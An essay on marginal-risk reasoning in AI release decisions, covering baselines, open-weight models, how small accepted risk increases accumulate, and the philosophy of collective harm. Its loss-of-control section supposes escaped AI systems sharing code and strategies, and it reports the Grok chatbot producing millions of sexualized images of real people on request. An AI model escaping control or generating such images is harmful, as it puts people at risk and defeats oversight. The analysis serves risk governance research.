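# Marginal-Risk Reasoning in AI Release Decisions and the Accumulation of Risk

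## What marginal risk means and how it decides a release

In AI policy, marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds compared with a stated baseline, usually what people can already obtain. Developers use it to decide whether to release a model, in what form, and with how much protection. In a typical case, a company has trained a language model about as capable as one that anyone can already download, and its testers find that the model gives some help with writing malicious software. The company can keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor customers' use and cut off those who misuse it, or publish the model for download and permanently give up that control.

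The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy for this kind of decision on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each model it considers publishing with the strongest downloadable model available at the time and with the leading closed models. It will approve its online service and the download separately. The basis for comparison in such a policy changes over time, because a model that DeepSeek or a rival publishes this winter can be the one used for comparison next summer.

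### Terms

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the older label "open source" because many publishers don't release their training data and code. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet.

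The difference matters because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with input from more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites can take a model down but copies remain elsewhere. A developer that later finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the corrected version.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model's capabilities: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and protecting the weights from theft. Most of these are weak on an open-weight model. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies, and a user can undo the refusal training with a little further training (fine-tuning).

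Absolute risk is the whole risk, from one model or from all available models together, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is what remains after a subtraction. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a method for comparing AI systems with the processes they replace, write it as

MR = R_new − R_baseline

where R_new is the risk with the new system and R_baseline the risk with the old one. A negative result means that the new system is safer. They treat R as a list of separate risks (safety, security, privacy and so on) rather than a single number.

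For an open-weight model release, R_new in the formula has to mean the risk in a world that contains both the new model and the older ones. In the formula's original example, an AI system replaces a human who scores applications, but older models stay on people's hard drives after a new one is released.

### The argument in premises

The case for releasing the company's model, written out in full, looks like this:

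1. The capability is public. People can already download a model that would help them with harmful tasks about as much as the new one. (Empirical.)
2. People who would misuse the new model can switch to the existing one. The term for this is substitution. (Empirical.)
3. So withholding the new model would prevent little harm. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. Withholding it would forgo benefits. (Empirical.)
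5. A developer should judge a release by what it changes, for better and for worse. (A value judgment.)

Under this reasoning, the company may publish the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) contains the core of the argument, which is that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

Whether the capability is already public depends on how close the developer is to the frontier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026. He cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk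 Management* (2026) gives a slightly longer gap of six to twelve months for general ability. A developer that trails the leaders can therefore be right that the capability is already public. That premise fails for a developer at the very front, though on these figures it may become true of the same model within a year.

Substitution is harder to establish. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions under which the risk of misuse would stay level when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's: bad actors must know about the rival's model and its capabilities, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. These conditions are also relevant to a release.

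Williams and colleagues consider the conditions on awareness and switching questionable and think the one on combined use is unlikely to hold. A would-be attacker may just use the best-known model, or may lack the hardware and skill to run a downloaded one. An attacker can also do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

Marginal-risk reasoning assumes that people would switch to another dangerous model if one were withheld. This assumption is about deliberate misuse, and a developer that applies it to accidents is making a mistake. People who get bad medical advice from a chatbot were not looking for a dangerous model. If a second chatbot has the same fault, it harms additional people, because the harm grows with the number of users.

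Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five benefits of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*: more people get a say in what counts as acceptable model behavior, innovation speeds up, science speeds up, outsiders can inspect the model, and the market becomes less concentrated. They attach caveats to these benefits and write that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented.

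Marginal-risk reasoning is also often applied inconsistently, to the risks of a release but not to its benefits. If an existing model would serve criminals about as well as the new one, it would presumably serve honest users nearly as well too, so the benefits of releasing the new model are also marginal. The case for release needs some difference, such as a lower price, a freer license or better performance in a neglected language, that helps honest users more than criminals.

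No experiment could settle the last premise. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects it, arguing that developers should be coordinating to build no AI that poses unacceptable risks.

### The choice of baseline

The comparison so far has been between the new model and one rival model. Other baselines are available, and the choice of baseline can decide the result.

In a hypothetical test, groups of 100 volunteers without special training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, each group with different help. In the group with the new model, 54 succeed. The uplift, meaning the improvement in performance from using the model, depends on which other group's result the testers subtract. All the figures below are invented.

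| Baseline | Successes under the baseline | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, internet only | 20 | +34 |
| Fixed past date: best models of 2023 | 24 | +30 |
| Developer's own previous model | 41 | +13 |
| Competitor's open-weight model | 52 | +2 |
| Best closed model, safeguards intact | 22 | +32 |
| Best closed model, safeguards bypassed | 61 | −7 |

The same test result, 54 successes, can look like a large danger, a negligible one or even an improvement, depending on the baseline. All of the rows are correct. The comparison with the internet measures how far AI as a whole has changed what an untrained person can do, while the comparison with the competitor's model measures what this single release would change. Readers can learn very little from a reported "+2" unless the developer names the baseline.

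The baselines are either fixed or moving. The number to subtract stays the same from year to year if the baseline is fixed, such as the internet without AI or the models of 2023. A moving baseline includes AI models already released, so the number changes as new models come out.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses the terms in its title for much the same contrast, and reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, draws a similar contrast in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), but between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments", which suggests that only a moving baseline gives a marginal risk. Readers of company documents therefore have to check which meaning of "marginal risk" is being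 used.

Closed models are the most awkward baseline, as the last two rows of the table show. If a closed model's safeguards hold, it gives a criminal little help, so an open-weight model of equal ability adds a great deal of risk. The open-weight model may add none if people can talk the closed model out of its refusals. Kapoor and Bommasani's group therefore argue against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, and say the analyst has to examine how well the closed model's protections work.

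In practice, developers use more than one baseline. OpenAI compared the risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models with those of both open and closed models then available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are released.

### Why the approach spread

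One reason is that absolute risk is very hard to measure. The harms that worry developers most, such as an engineered pandemic, are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and Williams and colleagues add that there is too little evidence to quantify them. A comparison can still be informative, because testers can give two groups the same task and count successes without knowing how likely a pandemic is.

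Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty in much more ordinary uses of AI. The correct answer needed to score a system may be unknowable, arrive years late, cost too much to establish, or be held by an organization that will not share it. They also observe that people accept the risk of existing systems mostly out of habit and seldom quantify it.

Marginal risk subtracts out the baseline risk, so an analyst can estimate it without knowing the baseline. But absolute risk is the baseline risk plus the marginal risk, so a small marginal risk shows that the total is tolerable only if the baseline was already tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how most mature safety-critical industries judge the risk that remains after precautions against acceptance criteria set in advance, within a stable baseline. AI developers, by contrast, increasingly rely on marginal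 risk, with baselines that differ between companies.

Marginal-risk reasoning also spread because early research on misuse had a defect. Several studies showed that a model could produce something alarming but didn't check whether a search engine would have produced it as well. If the same instructions are on Wikipedia, restricting the model does little to prevent misuse and still has drawbacks.

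Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 framework to repair this. They borrowed its structure from threat modeling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how it would proceed, who would attempt it and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need different analyses.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
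3. **Existing defenses.** Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add, given that existing risk and those defenses.
5. **Ease of defense.** Ask whether defenders can adapt to the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve.

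They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Only the 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues covered every step. Four of the other six offered no evidence on marginal risk, the deciding step.

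Three studies of AI misuse left out evidence needed to judge marginal risk. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing described unskilled scammers who leave the writing to a language model, but did not examine whether the resulting emails would get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. Musser estimated how much language models reduce the cost of writing propaganda, but not the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that escape moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues think is likely to be the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues studied whether open weights would give untrained people access to pandemic viruses, but did not compare the weights with information on the internet.

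The dangers could still be real. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot demonstrate an added risk on its own. Their framework, which they applied to two cases themselves, did not always favor openness.

They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They saw considerable marginal risk in sexual images made without consent. Older software such as Photoshop took skill, but anyone with a laptop or even a phone could now use a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and nobody could withdraw the models already in circulation.

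The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, when the example given was Llama 2 and ChatGPT each spotting the same programming error. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically. Such ratings become outdated as models improve, so anyone who cites this one today has to repeat the six steps.

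They also said explicitly that the framework is not a complete method for deciding on a release. It has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks or to account for what is lost by not releasing, and it covers only risks that people have already thought of. Of the premises in the argument above, it tests only whether the capability is public and whether withholding would prevent harm, so the others need separate support.

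### From consensus to caution

Within a year the idea had become close to standard. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of greater openness in AI should be assessed as marginal risk. In one of its examples, chatbots from 2023 had not significantly raised biosecurity risks, because people with only the internet found weapons-related information at similar rates. In another, the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images made without consent and in child abuse material.

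Although there was consensus on marginal risk as the standard, the same report noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Nearly two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

The 2025 report also said that companies or regulators must set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. Otherwise, many small increases in risk could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, a pattern the report compared to a frog in slowly heating water. The report noted that better defenses can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

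Bengio and colleagues are more reserved in the 2026 edition. They present marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models and call it complex in practice, because the effect of a release depends heavily on what happens afterwards. They repeat the warning that total risk can rise substantially even if the marginal risk of each release appears acceptable.

The invented test shows how that could begin. The company's model had 54 successes, two more than the competitor's model. If the company publishes its model, the strongest model that anyone can download will have 54 successes, and the next developer will subtract 54 from its own result. What happens to absolute risk when developers keep repeating this comparison and each release joins the baseline for the next?

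## How small accepted increases add up

If developers keep comparing each new model with the most dangerous one already available, absolute risk can rise without limit even though every release passes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and both editions of the international safety report warn of this in general terms. A short calculation shows which part of the release rule causes it and what else must be true for the warning to apply.

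### A limit on each step, none on the total

Let R₀ be the yearly probability of some severe harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, before the first release. R₁ is the probability after the first release, R₂ the probability after the second, and so on. A developer may release a model if it raises the probability by no more than a tolerance t:

Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁ ≤ t

To favor marginal-risk reasoning as much as possible, assume for now that substitution is perfect, meaning that everyone who wants to misuse a model picks the most dangerous one available. The risk then depends only on that model, so a release that is no more dangerous than the existing models adds no risk.

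Adding up the increases gives

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The accepted increases sum exactly to the total rise. The rule caps each bracket at t, so it caps the total only at n × t, and nothing caps n, the number of releases.

In an invented example, the yearly risk starts at 0.10% and the tolerance is 0.05 percentage points per release. If 20 releases in a row each add the full amount, the yearly risk rises to 1.10%, eleven times its starting level, even though every release passes the test. The chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 1% at a yearly risk of 0.10%, and about 10.5% at 1.10%. A single release that raised the risk by the same total would fail the test, because the increase would be 20 times the tolerance.

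A stricter tolerance slows the rise but doesn't stop it, because nothing limits the total. With t at 0.025 points, the risk reaches 1.10% after 40 releases instead of 20. Even Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, accepts this. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the safety organization Concordia AI, advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release.

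### Fixed and proportional tolerances

In the example above, each release adds the same 0.05 points, so the risk rises linearly with the number of releases. These increases don't "compound", although writers on this subject often say that small increases do.

Risk compounds only if the allowed increase grows with the current risk. Suppose a developer may add up to 10% of the current risk with each release. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ, and 20 releases multiply it by about 6.7.

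| Releases accepted | Yearly risk, tolerance of 0.05 points | Yearly risk, tolerance of 10% of current level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.60% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 1.10% | 0.67% |
| 30 | 1.60% | 1.74% |
| 40 | 2.10% | 4.53% |

The proportional tolerance is stricter at first, allowing the first release only 0.01 points, but its steps grow. From the 18th release onward, each step is larger than 0.05 points, and by the 29th the total exceeds the total under the fixed tolerance. A company that keeps promising "at most 10% more risk than what is already out there" therefore allows itself a larger increase each time.

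*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more victims than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to a single risk as it grows. Once a risk has grown sevenfold, a 10% increase adds seven times as many expected victims as a 10% increase in the original risk.

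*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and notes that developers release more models every year. Such growth can occur even with a fixed tolerance for each release if the number of releases keeps doubling and each release uses up its allowance, though both are strong assumptions. For example, if developers release 5 models in the first year, then 10, 20 and 40, and each adds 0.05 points of risk, the yearly increase goes from 0.25 points to 0.5, 1 and 2. Total risk then rises in a straight line with the number of releases but curves upward over time.

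### Smaller steps and more developers

Suppose a model would add 0.20 points of risk, so it fails under a tolerance of 0.05. The developer can instead publish three intermediate versions and then the final one, each adding 0.05 points over the last. All four pass, and the public ends up with the same model that failed.

David Krueger, whom Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI* introduces as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of the nonprofit Evitable, has pressed this point against marginal-risk reasoning. A developer can always shrink the marginal risk of a release, he argues, by keeping the same pace and taking smaller steps. (He also objects on moral grounds, but the quantitative objections don't depend on those.)

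Splitting a release is not necessarily a trick. People use the weaker version first, and if it causes trouble, the developer can hold back the rest. This advantage disappears if nobody checks for trouble between steps.

Krueger also argues that risk grows faster in proportion to the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10% that month. In the 20-release example, one developer releasing two models a year would take ten years to bring the risk to 1.10%, while ten such developers would take one year.

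This holds only if the developers overtake one another. If all ten publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each 0.05 points above last month's most dangerous one, the risk rises by only 0.05 points under perfect substitution, because an attacker needs just one of the ten. If the developers publish in turn, and each uses the previous company's model as its baseline, the full 0.50 points accumulate. Real releases fall somewhere between these cases, so multiplying by the number of developers gives an upper bound.

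### What can bring the baseline down

The risk would fall again if the most dangerous model left the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a provider can withdraw a closed model very quickly, since every request goes through its servers. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so a dangerous open-weight model stays in a moving baseline for good. The same work concludes that developers should not base open-weight releases on a comparison with their own previous open-weight release, a practice it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

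Removing a model from the big hosting sites is a partial remedy. Bengio and colleagues note that this is a significant barrier for many casual misusers.

Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so the effects of testing errors are permanent too. If testers estimate that a model adds 0.05 points when it actually adds 0.15, the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters after the error is discovered. The developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy, and the extra 0.10 points become part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison. A published model can also become more dangerous as people fine-tune it and connect it to better tools, which raises the risk between releases, when no developer is testing for it.

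Better defenses are the main factor that offsets these increases. They lower the risk even from models that nobody can withdraw. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and network operators can rehearse their response to an attack. Such defenses are the best reason to doubt that small increases must add up to a large one, and the six-step framework of Kapoor and colleagues already takes them into account.

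Defenses fit into the calculation easily. Suppose that between one release and the next, defenders remove a tenth of the existing risk:

Rₙ = 0.9 × Rₙ₋₁ + 0.05

With the same starting point of 0.10%, the risk after 20 releases is 0.45% instead of 1.10%, and it never passes 0.50%, the level at which defenders remove as much risk as each release adds. In general, if defenders remove a share d of the risk between releases, the total levels off at t/d. Steady progress in defense can therefore stop risk creep without any change to the release rule. With a proportional tolerance of 10%, there is no such plateau, and the risk keeps growing unless defenders remove more than about 9% of it between releases every time.

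But d depends on the time between releases. If releases come twice as often and defenders work at the same speed, defenders remove only about 5% between releases, and the plateau roughly doubles to 1%.

Defenders' time to prepare depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Those with access to the best closed models can use that gap to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at four to seven months, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For most of 2025 it was longer, at six to ten months.

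Nobody has a good estimate of d, so a developer that counts on future defenses to offset the risk from its release can't know how much they will offset. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of the measures work.

### Equal capability with weaker safeguards

So far every release has been slightly more capable than the one before. Risk can also rise without any gain in capability if a company weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weaker.

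Two companies might have equally capable closed models, one that refuses to help with fraud and one that doesn't. The careful company removes its refusals, reasoning that they prevent nothing because fraudsters can use the rival's model. If every fraudster would in fact switch and get the same help, removing the refusals adds no risk, so the decision is acceptable even with a tolerance of zero. This result depends on the assumption of perfect substitution, which the calculation so far makes without evidence.

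According to Williams and colleagues, the careful company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. If the company misjudges the first two, it will probably overestimate the rival's capability, because rivals' announcements may exaggerate what their models can do, and underestimate the rival's safeguards, because companies keep some of them confidential. Both errors would make weakening its own safeguards look safer than it is.

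Whether the total stays constant depends on the three conditions set out earlier: awareness, easy switching and no gain from combining models.

Suppose 1,000 people would use an AI model for fraud if one would help them, and 600 of them know about the rival's model and can use it. If the careful company has the more famous product and drops its refusals, up to 400 more people get help. A capability test would not detect this increase, because the two models are equally capable.

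A case from early 2026 shows how much awareness and ease of use can matter. Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years when users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would do the same on request. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images posted by Grok in the nine days before Elon Musk drew attention to the feature on December 31, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. By a conservative estimate, at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. On January 8, X restricted the feature to paying users, and the number of images dropped significantly.

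If Grok had been a perfect substitute for the older tools, it would have taken over their activity and added little. A fourteenfold increase is hard to reconcile with that. But the evidence has gaps. The totals include harmless pictures, and Musk's posts gave Grok a burst of publicity that most releases don't get. The restriction also left Grok's separate app and website open, so some people who stopped posting on X may have continued in private. Someone who tries a feature out of curiosity also behaves differently from someone who has planned a crime for months.

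That last difference matters for the substitution argument in general. A professional criminal group or a state agency probably follows new releases closely and has the hardware to run any of them, so it may well know about the alternatives and be able to switch easily. Casual misusers are the least likely to meet those conditions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that skilled people can narrow the gap between these groups over time by stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishing a version that anyone can download and run.

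The remaining condition is that nobody gains from combining models. Skilled attackers make this doubtful, because the professionals who could most easily switch to a rival's model are also the ones best able to combine the two.

### Accidents and loss of control

Substitution has no bearing on accidents, as the example of bad medical advice showed. Williams and colleagues also mention chatbots that assist a suicide attempt and conversations that feed a user's delusions. If a chatbot has 10 million users and one in 100,000 comes to serious harm, 100 people are harmed. A second company that removes the same protection from its own chatbot, also with 10 million users, adds another 100. The total stays the same only if all the second company's users switched from the first.

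Risk may also add up in loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Each system may bring its own chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of such an event, and say that two such models could double the risk. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The risk could also more than double, because escaped systems might exchange code and strategies or reinforce each other's harmful behavior.

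Comparing with the world before AI doesn't help much with loss-of-control risk either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk AI adds by first working out how often a harm occurs without language models, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. An analyst can subtract the cyberattacks that would have happened anyway, but can't do the same for rogue AI systems, because they wouldn't exist without AI.

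This concerns the number and quality of systems, whether open or closed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk.

### When several developers could each cause the same disaster

Krueger roughly estimates each frontier developer's marginal risk at between a third and a tenth of the total, because there are three to ten such developers, depending on how one counts. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably still unacceptable.

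A reader replied that the division is wrong when risks are high, because a disaster that one developer has caused leaves nothing for the others to add. In the reader's example, each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe enough by then. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome. With n developers, the probability of catastrophe is

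0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

which is 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.28% for three. The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than the 29.76 points that a third of the total would be.

Krueger accepted the correction and replied that the simple division works better for small risks, which is correct. If each of three developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

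The reply is right about the arithmetic, but the example counts against marginal comparison. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Their figures add up to 8.64 points, although the chance that everyone dies is over 89%. The increases in the 20-release example did sum to the total, because each developer counted only the releases before its own. When every developer treats all the others as given, most of the risk is left out of every developer's figure.

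Stopping all three together would remove the whole 89.28%. Krueger adds that a developer facing such odds would have its own reasons to stop, so the difficulty would be getting everyone to stop at once, not overcoming a temptation to cheat.

Both calculations treat developers' risks as independent, but developers build their systems with similar methods, so the risks are correlated. If two systems each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and can only fail together, the combined risk is still 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 1.5%, compared with 1.99% if the systems are independent. The difference grows with the number of systems. The chance that at least one of ten systems fails is 9.6% if they are independent and 1% if they are perfectly correlated.

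Correlation between failures therefore supports a developer's argument that one more system changes little. But it weakens the protection people get from using a variety of systems, such as by having one company's model catch the mistakes of another's. If ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail at once is practically zero if their failures are independent, but 1% if they are perfectly correlated.

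There is some evidence that models fail alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another. These rates were at least about double what the baselines would predict, and more accurate models agreed in their errors more often. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics and found that all of them failed on the same problem more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs implied. Shared mistakes on exam questions are only weak evidence about shared ways of escaping control, but they make it unsafe to assume by default that models fail independently.

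### Sudden races and slow creep

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparison with competitors can erode safety. One, the "race to the bottom," is sudden and doesn't require small steps to accumulate. If companies may weaken their safeguards to match the weakest on the market, the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them. Five companies with strong safeguards can all weaken them within weeks of a sixth doing so.

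Companies have a motive to follow, because safeguards take time and money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a mathematical model of this pressure that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. In the model, each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A lower level improves the firm's chance of winning the race to a transformative technology but makes disaster more likely if it wins. Each firm has a reason to cut its safety a little, and each cut gives the others a reason to do the same.

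*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race of this kind and found that those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. The participants, mostly from South Africa and Poland, were playing a game and had no board of directors, regulators or reputation to consider. The result therefore supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is among AI companies.

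Companies may act before a rival does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if developers included the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

In the other pattern, which the 2025 safety report calls the "boiling frog," each company judges, perhaps correctly, that its own contribution to risk is small, and nobody tracks the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise warns that absolute risk could increase across the industry without detection.

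One reason the accumulated increase might go undetected is that each step is too small to distinguish from chance. In the invented laboratory test described earlier, 54 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the new model and 52 of 100 with the competitor's. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way, so the testers would report no significant increase. If ten successive models each added two successes, the number would climb from 52 to 72 without a significant increase between any model and the one before it. To detect a two-point difference reliably, the testers would need nearly 10,000 volunteers in each group. Comparing the tenth model directly with the original would probably reveal the change with groups of 100, but a moving baseline doesn't require that comparison.

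The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that moving baselines may allow risk creep, but argues that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. If the careful developer loses its customers to them, its restraint protects fewer people than the developer hoped.

### How far the arithmetic goes

A limit on each step does not limit the sum. This is arithmetic, so no evidence about AI could overturn it. But the sum may not grow in practice. The 20-release example assumed that every release used its full tolerance. A developer that trails the frontier may add no risk, and 200 such releases would leave the risk at 0.10%. If defenses improve over the same period, the risk falls.

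The calculation also assumes that someone can measure R to within a twentieth of a percentage point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds its estimates from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. That is reasonable for a type of attack with a long record. For an event that has never happened, the uncertainty in the starting figure could easily exceed all twenty increases combined. A developer could then pass or fail the same model by choosing a different estimate.

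## Whether harm that others would enable anyway still counts

The argument for release includes the value judgment that a developer should judge a release by what it changes. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, the release changes little, so on this view the developer does little wrong. People use the same excuse about pollution, voting and the arms trade. Philosophers still debate the issue, often calling it "the problem of collective impact", as Nefsky (2023) does in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*.

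The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that refusing to do harm would make no difference in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in *Etyka*, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer could give the same excuse.

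Claiming that an act makes only a small difference differs from claiming that it makes none. A release that adds 0.05 percentage points of risk makes a small difference, while one that only duplicates existing models may make none.

### Small contributions to a large harm

In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits have moral doubts. Then they notice that each plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can tell the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the essay's words, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

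Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. Under what he calls the principle of divisibility, if a hundred similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each act has caused a hundredth of it. The principle applies to harms that come in degrees, such as a power cut that lasts slightly longer for every heater left on. It doesn't apply to an election, where a vote either decides the result or has no effect on it. But if only one household ignores the call to save electricity, and the effect never becomes noticeable, Glover is inclined to say that the household has done no harm.

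Derek Parfit (1984) made the problem harder with an example in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

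Parfit's principle for such cases concerns groups whose members will together cause suffering if enough of them act in a certain way, and will cause the most if all of them do. It holds that each member who knows this and expects enough others to take part acts wrongly by joining in. Parfit also considers a simpler explanation of why the torturers act wrongly, which is that each one adds a tiny amount of pain for each of a thousand people, and the total is as large as the pain each torturer used to inflict on one person.

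The two explanations give different results if only one torturer turns up for work and presses his button while the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The simpler explanation still implies that he acts wrongly, but the group explanation doesn't, because there is no group. Parfit thought he did act wrongly, but knew many people who disagreed.

Small probabilities work the same way. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. With invented numbers, if 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the engineers should expect one about every ten days. Similarly, if the attack in question would harm 10 million people, each release that uses the full tolerance of 0.05 points from earlier adds 5,000 expected victims a year.

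Individual choices can also add up to harm when nobody has done anything wrong. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1966 about the passenger trains of Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the railway was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people deciding how to make a single trip went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue the service and ended it in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

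Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". A hundred consumers can each make a sensible choice and together bring about a result they would have voted against. The commuters' dismay doesn't prove that they would have paid enough to save the trains, but Kahn's general point doesn't depend on that. A series of reasonable choices is no evidence that anyone has considered the result and found it acceptable. The commuters at least bore the consequences of their own choices, while the villagers had no say in what happened to their lunch.

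### When refusing would prevent nothing

If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, then neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did. In 1984 Parfit found it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

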